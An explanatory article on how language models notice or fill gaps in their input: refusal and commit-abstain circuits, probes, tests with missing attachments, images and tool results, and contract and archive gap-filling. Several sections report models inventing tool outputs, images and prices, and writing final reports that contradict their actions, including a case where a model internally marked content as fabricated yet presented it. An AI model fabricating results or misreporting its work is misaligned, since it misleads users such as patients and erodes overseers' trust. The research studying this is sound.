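Another of the paper's measurements suggests that models recognised the gap less firmly in attempts they went on to fail, which is less clear-cut than the title's suggestion that they knew and answered anyway. When interrupted, models said "I don't know" less often in failed attempts than in successful ones, and when they did say it, they gave those words a lower probability.

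### The default refusal circuit in Claude

Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism that determines whether they answer or decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by tracing how its internal features influence one another and its output. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

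IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* explains that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, unless features for a "known entity" become active and override the refusal. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these features, so the model answers.

The override can misfire because a model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the requested information about him, and the model can then produce a plausible answer anyway.

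Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and showed that changing them affected the model's behaviour. They tested only English prompts, but *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes experiments with Arabic ones. The model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the researcher could still steer its output using the recognition features. This fits the idea that these features track familiarity rather than accuracy.

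The account was developed for gaps in memory, but it might extend to the discharge letter, where "amlodipine" is a very familiar name and only this patient's dose is missing. If recognising the drug were enough to switch off the refusal, the model would give a dose as confidently as it answers questions about Michael Jordan. This is a conjecture because the experiments concerned what a model remembers about a person or place, while here the model has to check whether the letter states a dose.

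### Probes for unanswerability

A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict something from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. Liu and colleagues trained probes to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. Each probe takes the numbers *x* from one layer, multiplies them by learned weights *θ*, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

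*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*·*x*))

They trained on 2,000 pairs of problems and sampled 1,000 tokens from the model's reasoning on each problem. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probabilities over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the figure. By the end of its reasoning, a model may already have written that the problem lacks information, in which case the probe is partly detecting that statement. Also, since o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, a probe could learn to recognise traces of its editing, such as slightly odd phrasing, instead of the missing premise. Testing the same probe on documents with lines cut by a scanner would help to rule out the second possibility, because those omissions would carry no traces of o3-mini's editing.

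The accuracy also covers all the problems together. It would support the claim that models err knowingly only if it were high on the problems where the model failed to abstain.

### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined models at the moment just before they write the first word of an answer. At that point, a model has given every token in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen and colleagues picked out 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for an input *x* is

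Δ(*x*) = *z*_c − *z*_a

where *z*_c is the highest score of any answering token and *z*_a is the highest score of any abstaining token. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. Suppose that, for the discharge letter, "5" scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 12. The margin is 2, which makes "5" about 7.4 times as probable, because the ratio of the two probabilities is e^Δ.

This is a crude way to classify responses. "The dose is missing" would count as an answer because it begins with "The". But when Nguyen and colleagues compared the margin with the complete responses, it correctly predicted 97.6% of the time whether the model would answer or abstain. Most of the exceptions were responses that began as one and turned into the other.

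Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were tested on three sets of questions. KUQ contains questions that nobody can answer, while SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain questions whose sources have gaps. Answering a MuSiQue question requires several documents, and the unanswerable version of the question lacks one of them.

They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows their results averaged over the ten models.

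| Question set | AUROC | Unanswerable, but leaned towards answering | Answerable, but leaned towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.789 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.786 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.858 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

The AUROC depends only on how the questions rank, so it can be high even if a model answers every question. If unanswerable questions had margins around 1 and answerable ones had margins around 5, the ranking would be perfect, but the model would never abstain. This is one simple way for a model to register a gap and still answer, because the signal lowers the margin but not below zero.

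On MuSiQue, the dataset that most resembles a letter with a lost page, the margins were skewed towards abstaining instead. The models leaned towards answering only 10% of the questions with a missing document, but towards abstaining on 42% of those with all their documents. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable questions, even though its AUROC was a respectable 0.875. A general tendency to answer therefore cannot explain all the results.

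### Finding the components that move the margin

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from other positions in the text, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. Every one of these components adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the scores. The margin can therefore be split into contributions:

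Δ(*x*) = *κ*(*x*) + Σ *v*ₖ(*x*)

Here *vₖ* is the contribution of component *k*, and *κ* is the part that does not come from any component. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

A component's large contribution might be the same for every question, so size alone does not show which components matter. Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's parameters unchanged and adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Starting from those settings, they repeated the adjustment twice, once with an added push to open every gate and once with an added push to close every gate.

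If a component has no effect on the separation, its gate follows the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept only the components that received the same label at least eight times.

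The remaining components make up what is called the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%, and about a quarter of its components were MLP blocks. The circuit's contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88.4% of cases, so a small part of the model accounts for most of its tendency to answer or abstain.

The two labels are easy to misread. Whether a gate opens or closes depends mainly on the difference between the component's average contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions. The first two components in this table are invented, and the third is an example from Nguyen and colleagues.

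| Average on answerable questions | Average on unanswerable questions | Difference | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |
| 0 | −2 | +2 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |

The component in the second row favours abstaining when information is missing and otherwise has no effect, as a gap detector should, but the procedure would probably label it commitment-promoting. The component in the third row always favours answering, most strongly when the model should abstain, yet it gets the opposite label.

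### Whether the abstention signal comes too late

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that signals for answering build up in the models' earlier layers, and that signals for abstaining arrive later and are often too weak to override them. Part of the evidence is a running total of contributions across the layers, in which positive values favour answering. About 80% of the way through, the total is positive even when the model goes on to abstain, but it then drops sharply below zero. When the model wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through and then falls too little to produce an abstention.

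These models therefore normally abstain through a late reversal, and when they answer despite noticing a gap, the reversal is too small. The components labelled commitment-promoting also tend to come earlier. Up to the 80% point, they outnumbered the others in all ten models, by 1.8 to 1 on average, though the ratio was only 1.1 to 1 in the two Gemma models.

To test what the components do, the researchers removed them. Removing the abstention-promoting ones changed 17.1% of all test cases from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining, as expected. Removing the commitment-promoting ones also made the models answer more often, when it should have made them more cautious. It changed 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also reduced the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components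 from outside the circuit.

Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of this change counterintuitive and explain that the components sustain the separation between the two kinds of question. The definition of the labels suggests a more specific reason. If the commitment-promoting group includes gap detectors like the one in the second row of the table, switching them off would remove much of what makes the model abstain. The account of early commitment opposed by late correction would then be too simple, because the group named for commitment would also contain some of the signals for abstention.

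The components' effects matched their labels more closely when the researchers strengthened them instead. When they multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to 3, the model wrongly answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but wrongly abstained on 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect.

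At much higher settings, multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 10 or more nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but multiplying the abstention-promoting ones by even 1,000 left most of the wrongful answers in place. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that abstention signals are inherently weak. But such settings are far outside a model's normal operation and could make it produce nonsense, which would count as an answer because every token outside the list of 17 does. The smaller adjustments are better evidence, and they show an influence in both directions.

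This account also seems to reverse Anthropic's, in which the model refuses by default and recognition switches the refusal off. Both could be right about the models and questions they cover. Lindsey and colleagues studied whether a model recognises a name, while Nguyen and colleagues mostly used questions that are difficult for other reasons. For example, a model can recognise every name in a MuSiQue question and still lack a document it needs to answer.

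### From a decodable signal to knowledge

It is tempting to say that a model "knows" about a gap if a probe or a margin can detect it. Nguyen and colleagues make a more careful argument from information theory. Let *Y* be whether the question is answerable and *r* the model's final hidden state. The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The margin is calculated from the hidden state, and a calculation cannot add information about *Y*, so

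*I*(*r*; *Y*) ≥ *I*(Δ; *Y*) > 0

The second part holds because the margin separates the questions better than chance, so the hidden state must contain some information about whether the question is answerable. But the hidden state is calculated from the input text, so the text contains at least as much information about *Y*. The cut-off discharge letter, for example, fully determines whether it states a dose, but we wouldn't say that the letter knows this, so containing information about *Y* isn't enough to count as knowing it.

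A model "knows" about a gap in a stronger sense only if it uses the information. Studies that change the signal are more convincing evidence of this than studies that only read it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that altered hidden states along the directions probes had found and changed how often models abstained. Their own experiments with strengthened components also suggest that models use the signal. Even so, a model could respond to a cue that merely accompanies gaps, such as an unusual question format, and would then fail on documents without the cue.

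In some of the cases that Nguyen and colleagues count as unsupported commitment, the model may have missed the gap. They define unsupported commitment as answering despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable, but they measure it by counting every unanswerable question with a margin of zero or more. An average AUROC of 0.811 shows that a signal of unanswerability exists across the whole set, but it did not appear in the margin for the 27% that lean towards an answer. A small classifier trained on the circuit's contributions detects some of these gaps, so the individual contributions evidently contain information that is lost in their sum. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, and the model itself may not have been using that information.

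One of the paper's examples shows how uncertain the count can be. A passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures did not return to parliament, and the question asks, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B responded that Labour's key figures did not return. This counts as an unsupported answer, but it corrects the question's false premise, which AbstentionBench would treat as abstaining. The components in the circuit added up to −5.22, clearly in favour of abstaining, but the full margin was +1.37, so the influence that led the model to answer came from outside the circuit.

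### Direct answers and long reasoning

The margin applies to models that answer straight away. A reasoning model usually starts by working through the problem, as in "Okay, so I have this problem here", so its first token is little indication of whether it will eventually abstain. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that what happens after the first token is only partly understood, even in the models they studied.

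A model reads its own earlier text as it writes. If it notes that the dose is missing, that note becomes part of the input for everything that follows, which should make abstaining easier. But if it writes "let's assume 5 mg", that also becomes part of the input, and a few hundred words later the assumed figure looks much like one that came from the letter. This could explain why the models in the two studies of reasoning mention a gap and then calculate as if nothing were missing, though neither study tested this explanation directly.

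The written working also may not reflect the process that produces the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* asks whether Claude's step-by-step explanations describe the steps it took or sometimes make up a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. If explanations are sometimes made up in this way, a model could write that a premise is missing without this affecting its answer, or register a gap that its working never mentions. Measuring the margin repeatedly during the reasoning, before and after the first mention of the gap, would show whether the remark changes anything. The test would also have to cover larger models, because the main analysis of the circuit stops at 14 billion parameters.

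## Tests in which the file, image or tool result never arrived

Suppose the doctor's office attaches the discharge letter, but the upload fails and the model receives only the question "What dose does the letter give?" If it answers that the letter gives 5 mg, it has made up the source as well as the dose. A missing input is the clearest test of plausibility-filling because every detail the model attributes to the letter is invented. With the cut-off scan, somebody had to read the remaining text before calling the dose invented, and readers could disagree about what that text implied.

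A model can answer cautiously and still fail this test. The model should say that no letter arrived. "The letter does not state a dose" is a false claim about a document the model never received, and the real letter may well state one. That answer could also lead the office to make a phone call when it only needs to upload the file again. A false claim about the model's own input, such as a description of a file it never received, is an input hallucination.

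### Anthropic's prompts with missing tools and attachments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the company's tests of the new model, describes two sets of 500 prompts that test for this. Prompts in the first set ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. A response counts as a hallucination if it leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output. Prompts in the second set are missing something they depend on, such as an attachment, a previous conversation or the text for a slot in a template, and the model should ask for it.

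Anthropic publishes the share of responses without a hallucination. The table shows how often two of its models hallucinated, calculated by subtracting Anthropic's April 2026 figures from 100%. The figures come from a press article, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 Has a 92% Honesty Rate, Fewer Hallucinations* (2026).

| Model | Invented a tool result | Invented a missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% | 6.2% |
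| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.5% | 8.2% |

One sentence in the article wrongly puts the hallucination rates at around 90%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, confirms that the 84.8% figure for that model's tool prompts is the share without a hallucination.

Anthropic built the tool set by keeping prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated, because it wanted a difficult test for later models. The 15.2% therefore doesn't show how often Mythos Preview invents tool results in ordinary use, and Opus 4.6 will look worse on this set than it would on prompts that weren't selected this way. The difference of two percentage points on missing references, measured on 500 prompts, could easily be due to chance.

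Even a small hallucination rate can matter when a program runs unattended. If the program processes ten thousand letters overnight and 1% of the uploads fail, a hallucination rate of 6.2% would leave about six patients with records based on letters the model never saw.

In May 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best result yet on the tool prompts. On missing references, it did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 and worse than Mythos Preview, though the margins of error overlapped. On all four of Anthropic's tests of factual memory, it gave fewer wrong answers than the five other models, mainly because it abstained more. Abstaining more on factual questions evidently did not bring a clear improvement with missing attachments. Anthropic treats these as separate problems, attributing errors about the world to poor calibration and errors about the model's own situation to a lack of self-awareness.

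Anthropic wrote these prompts and ran the tests itself, as it did for most of the tests in the card. A company that both trains the model and chooses the prompts has a lot of influence over the result, though that is no reason to think the figures are wrong.

### The automated audits of newer Claude models

Anthropic's cards for its later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 report input hallucination as one score in a large automated audit. In the audit, one language model plays the users and sets up the scenarios, and another judges how the tested model behaved. The 500-prompt sets are not among the honesty tests in either card.

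Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, covers about 3,200 of these investigations. The average score for input hallucination was slightly higher than for earlier models, but within expected noise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, covers about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than its predecessors.

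These scores cannot continue the series from April. The audit's definition includes misrepresenting files, tool results and earlier messages that did arrive, so a model that misreads a document also scores badly. The judge scores every conversation for input hallucination, even if nothing was missing from it, and Anthropic warns that this makes the absolute values hard to interpret. In the September audit, Anthropic's own Mythos 5 was the judge and ran many of the investigations. The improvement in Mythos 5.1 is probably real, but the doctor's office cannot learn from the audit how often the model would invent an attachment that failed to upload.

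### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

OpenAI ran a version of this test for its GPT-5 system card by deleting the images that questions referred to. According to a secondary report, its older model o3 answered 86.7% of the time anyway. OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, so the figure is weak evidence about its current products.

The most detailed study of how models respond to missing images comes from Stanford. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and gave them to models without any images. They call it a mirage when a model describes a non-existent image without expressing uncertainty or saying that it is making an assumption.

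GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants each produced mirages, or descriptions of images that never arrived, more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that were correct for the tissue it named.

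GPT-5 served as the judge, and its instructions could have made the rate too high or too low. A response counted as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a general answer that described no image could be included. An answer such as "this mole may be a melanoma" could be left out because it expresses uncertainty, even though it implies that the model saw a mole. The examples clearly show that the behaviour was common in these models, but the exact percentages depend on how the judge handled such cases.

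Mirages became more common when Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence in the data, and most of the models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Developers use instructions like this to make answers more faithful to an image, which helps when there is one. Without an image, the instruction apparently acts as further evidence that one is present.

The same models noticed missing images more often in their consumer apps than through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to a question made the app versions invent content about as often as the API versions did. This test is harsher because the prompt gives the model false information, but it is also realistic, since a program might lose the attachments and still pass on their number.

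### Invented scans that show disease

Asadi and colleagues included the same line about an attachment when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, repeating each request 200 times. The most common results included "normal" and responses with no diagnosis, some of which reported that there was no image. Diseases taken together were more common than either. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

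Invented findings can do as much damage when they are reassuring as when they are alarming. In the main test, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray it had never received and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. A clinic that relied on this report might not look at the real X-ray.

As with the base models that spread their guesses across several doses, the uncertainty is visible only when someone compares many answers. One response might report a heart attack and another a normal trace, but a patient who asks once gets one firm diagnosis.

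Asadi and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in how developers train models on images and text together. The training rewards the model for answering questions about images correctly, so if the wording of a question is enough to predict the answer, the model can earn the reward without using the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds a second reason, that ordinary training never shows the model what to do when the image is unusable. The model then answers as if it had filled in the image from the question.

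That study used images that did arrive but were blank or unrelated to the question. Before any special training, the models it tested, built on ten different base models, gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of such questions. Training them to decline eliminated unsupported answers about blank images, and most of those that remained involved wrong images from the right field. A chest X-ray of the wrong patient is harder to reject than an empty file because everything except the patient matches the question.

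### High scores without the pictures

A model that answers without an image can also be right, and Asadi and colleagues measured how often. They gave four leading models six well-known tests of image and video understanding, first as intended and then with the pictures removed. Their "mirage score" is

(accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Averaged over the six tests, each model kept 70% to 80% of its normal accuracy. On individual tests, models kept 60% to 99%, with the highest percentages on medical tests.

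Part of this is luck, because a random guess on a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. The next table gives accuracy with and without images for three of the models, calculated from the paper's counts of right answers. MicroVQA covers microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine and MMMU-Pro covers university subjects.

| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 43.8% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 76.0% → 47.9% |
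| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 44.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 68.0% → 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 32.1% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 81.0% → 44.6% |
| Picking at random | 20% | 20% | 25% |

All three models did clearly better than chance without seeing the images. But they lost more accuracy than the averages suggest, especially Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA it kept 47% of its accuracy, and about a quarter of its accuracy above chance. By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images was no greater than the accuracy that the images added on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, although they write that it was greater in every case.

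These results are also weaker evidence about honesty than the answers to the 200 open questions. The instructions for all three tests required the models to select exactly one answer, so a model that noticed the missing image had no permitted way to report it.

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

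The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on questions from the same source, and the radiologists presumably had not. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written, such as which answers tend to go with which wording, that would be useless with a real patient. But the result does show that a model can get the top score on this test without seeing a single X-ray, so a high score is not evidence that a model used the images.

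### Whether a model used the image it received

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning existing tests by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in the three tests in the table. Fewer questions were faulty than this suggests, because the method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by chance. If three models each picked independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, and the method would remove them all.

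Without the image, all three models had failed the 428 questions that remained from MMMU-Pro. With the image they got 67% to 73% right, which is strong evidence that they were using it. On the 240 questions that remained from MicroVQA, they got only 15% to 23% right with the image, about what random choice would give. The cleaned test is unusually hard because it keeps the questions whose wording misled all three models. Even so, GPT-5.1's 61.5% on the full MicroVQA test does not mean that it can interpret 61.5% of microscope images.

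It is harder to tell whether a model used the image in one particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) approaches this by comparing two responses from a model *M* to the same question *q*, one with the image *x* and one without it:

*r*_img = *M*(*x*, *q*) and *r*_∅ = *M*(∅, *q*)

If the model gives what looks like an image-based answer both with and without the image, the study takes this as a sign that it may have ignored the image when it had one. The study calls the resulting label a behavioural proxy, because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image. This caution is justified. A model asked whether an X-ray shows a fracture could guess "yes" without the image and correctly see the fracture with it, so its answers would match even though it had used the image.

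The equivalent check for a discharge letter is to send the question again without the letter. If the model still reports 5 mg, its first answer is no evidence that it read the dose, even if the letter was attached and does give 5 mg.

### Telling the model that the image is gone

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 the same questions without images. In one, they left out the image without mentioning it. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three tests when they told the model. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in 23 with the first prompt and in 5 with the second.

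This is odd, because the model had the same information about the answer in both cases. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model works in two modes. It reasons cautiously from the text of the question when told to guess, but when it proceeds as if the image were there, it also uses patterns in how the test was written. The researchers also found that Gemini 3 Pro, when given no images, scored higher on two tests if the prompt named the test, which suggests that it had learned something about the tests themselves in training.

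Other explanations are possible. The extra instruction also included a request for a reason, which could change how the model approaches the question. The comparison also covers only one model. Asadi and colleagues do not identify what happens inside the model, and they describe their account of the mechanism as an inference.

Whatever its cause, the finding is a problem for test designers, who often ask a model to guess without the image so that they can find and remove questions that don't need one. If models do worse when they are asked to guess than when they answer as if they had seen the image, this method will miss some of those questions. Tests that score only right answers would also give a model a higher score for acting as if it had seen the image.

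### Agents that report results they never received

An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading what they return. Anthropic's prompts with unavailable tools test only some of the ways this can go wrong, since in practice a tool may also fail halfway or return nothing. An empty result is ambiguous, because a search for a patient's allergies may return nothing either because the patient has none or because the search failed.

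User reports of coding agents such as Claude Code inventing results are anecdotal and can't show how common the problem is, because people tend to post about failures and not about the many times an agent correctly reported an error. Anthropic's pilot users of Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned occasional hallucinations and overeager workarounds when tools were deliberately unavailable, but Anthropic gives no counts, so their feedback has the same limitation.

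Anthropic reviewed Sonnet 5's training more systematically, sampling tens of thousands of transcripts from across the training. It found a clear increase in fabricated information, especially where making something up allowed the model to solve a task with missing information. In one transcript, a user wanted the total price of three water heaters from an online shop and asked for the dollar figure only. The model had no tools. In its reasoning, it called its estimates "pure speculation" and tried $8,200, $8,700 and $7,497, but its reply to the user was only "$8,400.00".

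The increase fits the argument that models learn to guess when training rewards only definite answers, although Anthropic does not identify a cause. In the automated audit for the same card, the finished Sonnet 5 hallucinated missing inputs less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, did.

The review of Sonnet 5 also describes a few transcripts in which the model wrote a malformed tool call in its reasoning, then made up long sequences of interruptions from the user or the system. A plausible explanation is that the program running the model did not recognise the call, so it never paused the model to insert a real result. The model would then have kept predicting text, and the most likely text after a tool call is some kind of reply.

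Anthropic has a controlled test for a related problem, in which software fills the gap before the model reports the result. The model analyses data that includes a few broken measurements, using code that may treat them as zeros. If nine readings are 10 and the tenth is broken, the average should be 10, but this code would give 9. Models that failed usually noticed the questionable method but reported the number anyway, like the reasoning models that mention a missing premise and then answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was particularly prone to this. Opus 4.8 was the first model that never reported a false number in the test, and Anthropic found no failures in Opus 5 either. Both cards describe small tasks, though, and Anthropic calls the test a toy that is less informative about long tasks, where such failures are most likely.

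Failures also occur in longer tasks, but Anthropic's figures for them are low. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a set of tasks shared by all the models, it found such reports in 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The search counted only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The card also does not separate false reports that followed a failed tool call from other kinds.

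Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into plain English. Among transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, it found some in which the model made something up while its internal activity represented the content as fabricated. The translations are themselves a model's output and could be wrong, and most of the transcripts came from an early version of Mythos 5.1. If the translations are right, the model sometimes gave the user a result that it had represented internally as made up, so not every invented result comes from failing to notice that nothing came back.

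## When filling a gap is accurate, and how it should be labelled

The text that remains in an incomplete document often contains clues to the missing part, whereas a failed upload gives a model nothing from which to infer the file's contents. The best evidence that models can use such clues comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), in which Arbel and Hoffman hid clauses in real contracts and found that language models could usually work out what the parties had agreed.

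Courts face this problem when a contract does not cover a dispute. Legal scholars have long assumed that the rest of the document reveals little about a missing term, so a judge must supply it from standard legal rules or her own policy views. Critics of using language models for this work objected that nobody could check the results, since there is no agreed right answer. Researchers can meet this objection by hiding a clause that the parties did write, because the original wording shows what they agreed.

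### Hidden clauses in real contracts

The first experiment used three contracts. One was between a booking agency and a rapper, and its hidden clause entitled the agency to commission even if the concert never took place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the cause. Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute in which the rapper cancels after a fall. They showed readers the rest of the contract and asked whether the agency should still get its commission. The four possible answers were "yes, in full", "yes, in part" and two versions of "no". The other disputes concerned an injured worker who settled his claim without telling his lawyers, and a manufacturer that made extra bottles because of a customer's forecast.

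The readers were 465 people recruited online, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times without web access or other tools. The online participants chose the right answer 55% of the time, the lawyers and judges 59%, and the models 88.3%. Random guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered everything correctly, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, scored 70%. The difference between the lawyers and judges and the other human readers was not statistically significant. Paid survey participants may not read a long contract closely.

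A follow-up question asked for a detail of the same clause, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. The models got both questions right 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for the human readers. The models therefore inferred the general effect of a clause more reliably than its exact terms. In the bottle dispute, 84 runs correctly said that the customer had to pay, but none identified the right price. Nearly all chose the price listed in the contract's first section, whereas the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge current prices or the cost of materials plus storage.

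The task was easier because the right answer was always among the four options. Another section of the artist's contract also partly answered the question, stating that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". Many readers would attribute the answer to that sentence under the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which leaves hardly any gap to fill. Arbel and Hoffman point out that the sentence does not settle how much the artist owes or mention gross negligence. Only 32.2% of the online participants answered this question correctly, so a model that finds the relevant sentence is still useful.

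### Memory, custom and the document itself

A model could also score well by remembering the contracts from training. To make this less likely, Arbel and Hoffman took the three agreements from PACER, a database of US federal court filings that charges for access and is hard to copy in bulk. They repeated the experiment with 119 commercial contracts filed with the US securities regulator, mostly in 2026, and the six models averaged 87%. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had finished training in August 2025, before 112 of these contracts were filed. On those 112, they scored 91.1% and 88.4%, the same as their overall rates.

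For those two models, these checks rule out memory of the particular documents but not of many similar ones. Arbel and Hoffman therefore repeated the first experiment without the contracts, giving the models only each contract's title and a description of the dispute. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. The models had beaten chance by 63 percentage points with the contracts and still beat it by 43 without them, which fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two thirds of the success came from general expectations about such deals. Removing the contract did not reduce accuracy in the lawyers' fee and bottle disputes. In the artist's case, accuracy dropped almost to chance, perhaps because the sentence about cancellations was also removed.

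A model can therefore make a correct inference while relying little on the document it was given. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, and they describe the models as too obstinate in their predictions.

Arbel and Hoffman also asked models yes-or-no questions about 145 contracts. On the disputes that models usually got wrong without the contract, supplying it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%. They take this as evidence that the text made a real difference. It clearly changed many answers, but 49% is no better than random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

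### Writing the missing text without options

Models are less impressive at recovering missing text when they have to write it themselves. In *What am I missing here?*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) removed sentences from 400 short stories, 400 recipes and 400 Wikipedia articles, then asked three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to fill in the blank. Average scores on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, ranged from 0.31 for Wikipedia to 0.53 for recipes, which the researchers call only moderate. The scores were no higher even though the models had probably seen many of the documents in training.

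An annotator, who was one of the researchers, then compared the generated sentences with the originals without knowing which was which. For Wikipedia, where similarity was lowest, the annotator judged the generated sentence at least as good as the original in 39 to 41 of 50 cases, depending on the model. How well a sentence fits is therefore poor evidence that it matches the original. A sentence can differ from the original and still be true, but a reader who checks a filled gap only by whether it sounds right will probably miss most of the errors.

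Some historians have a stronger reason to fill gaps. Archives often contain little about enslaved people and others whose lives people in power didn't think worth recording. The scholar Saidiya Hartman argues that accepting only what survives in the archive repeats that exclusion. In her method, critical fabulation, she uses storytelling to explore what might have happened, within limits set by the surviving evidence and without presenting the result as fact.

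*Critical Confabulation*, a study of historical archives by Sui and colleagues, tested whether language models could help with this. It covered 156 little-known people in a collection of Black writing and thought. OpenAI's o3 turned the documents about each person into a timeline of usually about six events, each described in one sentence. The researchers hid one event at a time and asked a language model to reconstruct it, given its date range.

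To limit how much the models could rely on memory, the researchers searched the entire public training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models, and excluded documents and names that appeared often in it. OLMo-2's scores did not differ significantly from those of comparable models whose training data the researchers could not search, so there was no sign that memory had given those models an advantage.

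GPT-5-chat scored highest, at 59.7%, when the prompt also specified the type of event. Most models scored below 50%. A program counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the hidden event met a threshold based on human judgements, so a "correct" answer could still contain wrong details. Models did best on a person's roles, at 44.8%, and worst on thoughts and opinions, at 24.9%. A biography that filled its gaps this way would be least reliable about what the person thought.

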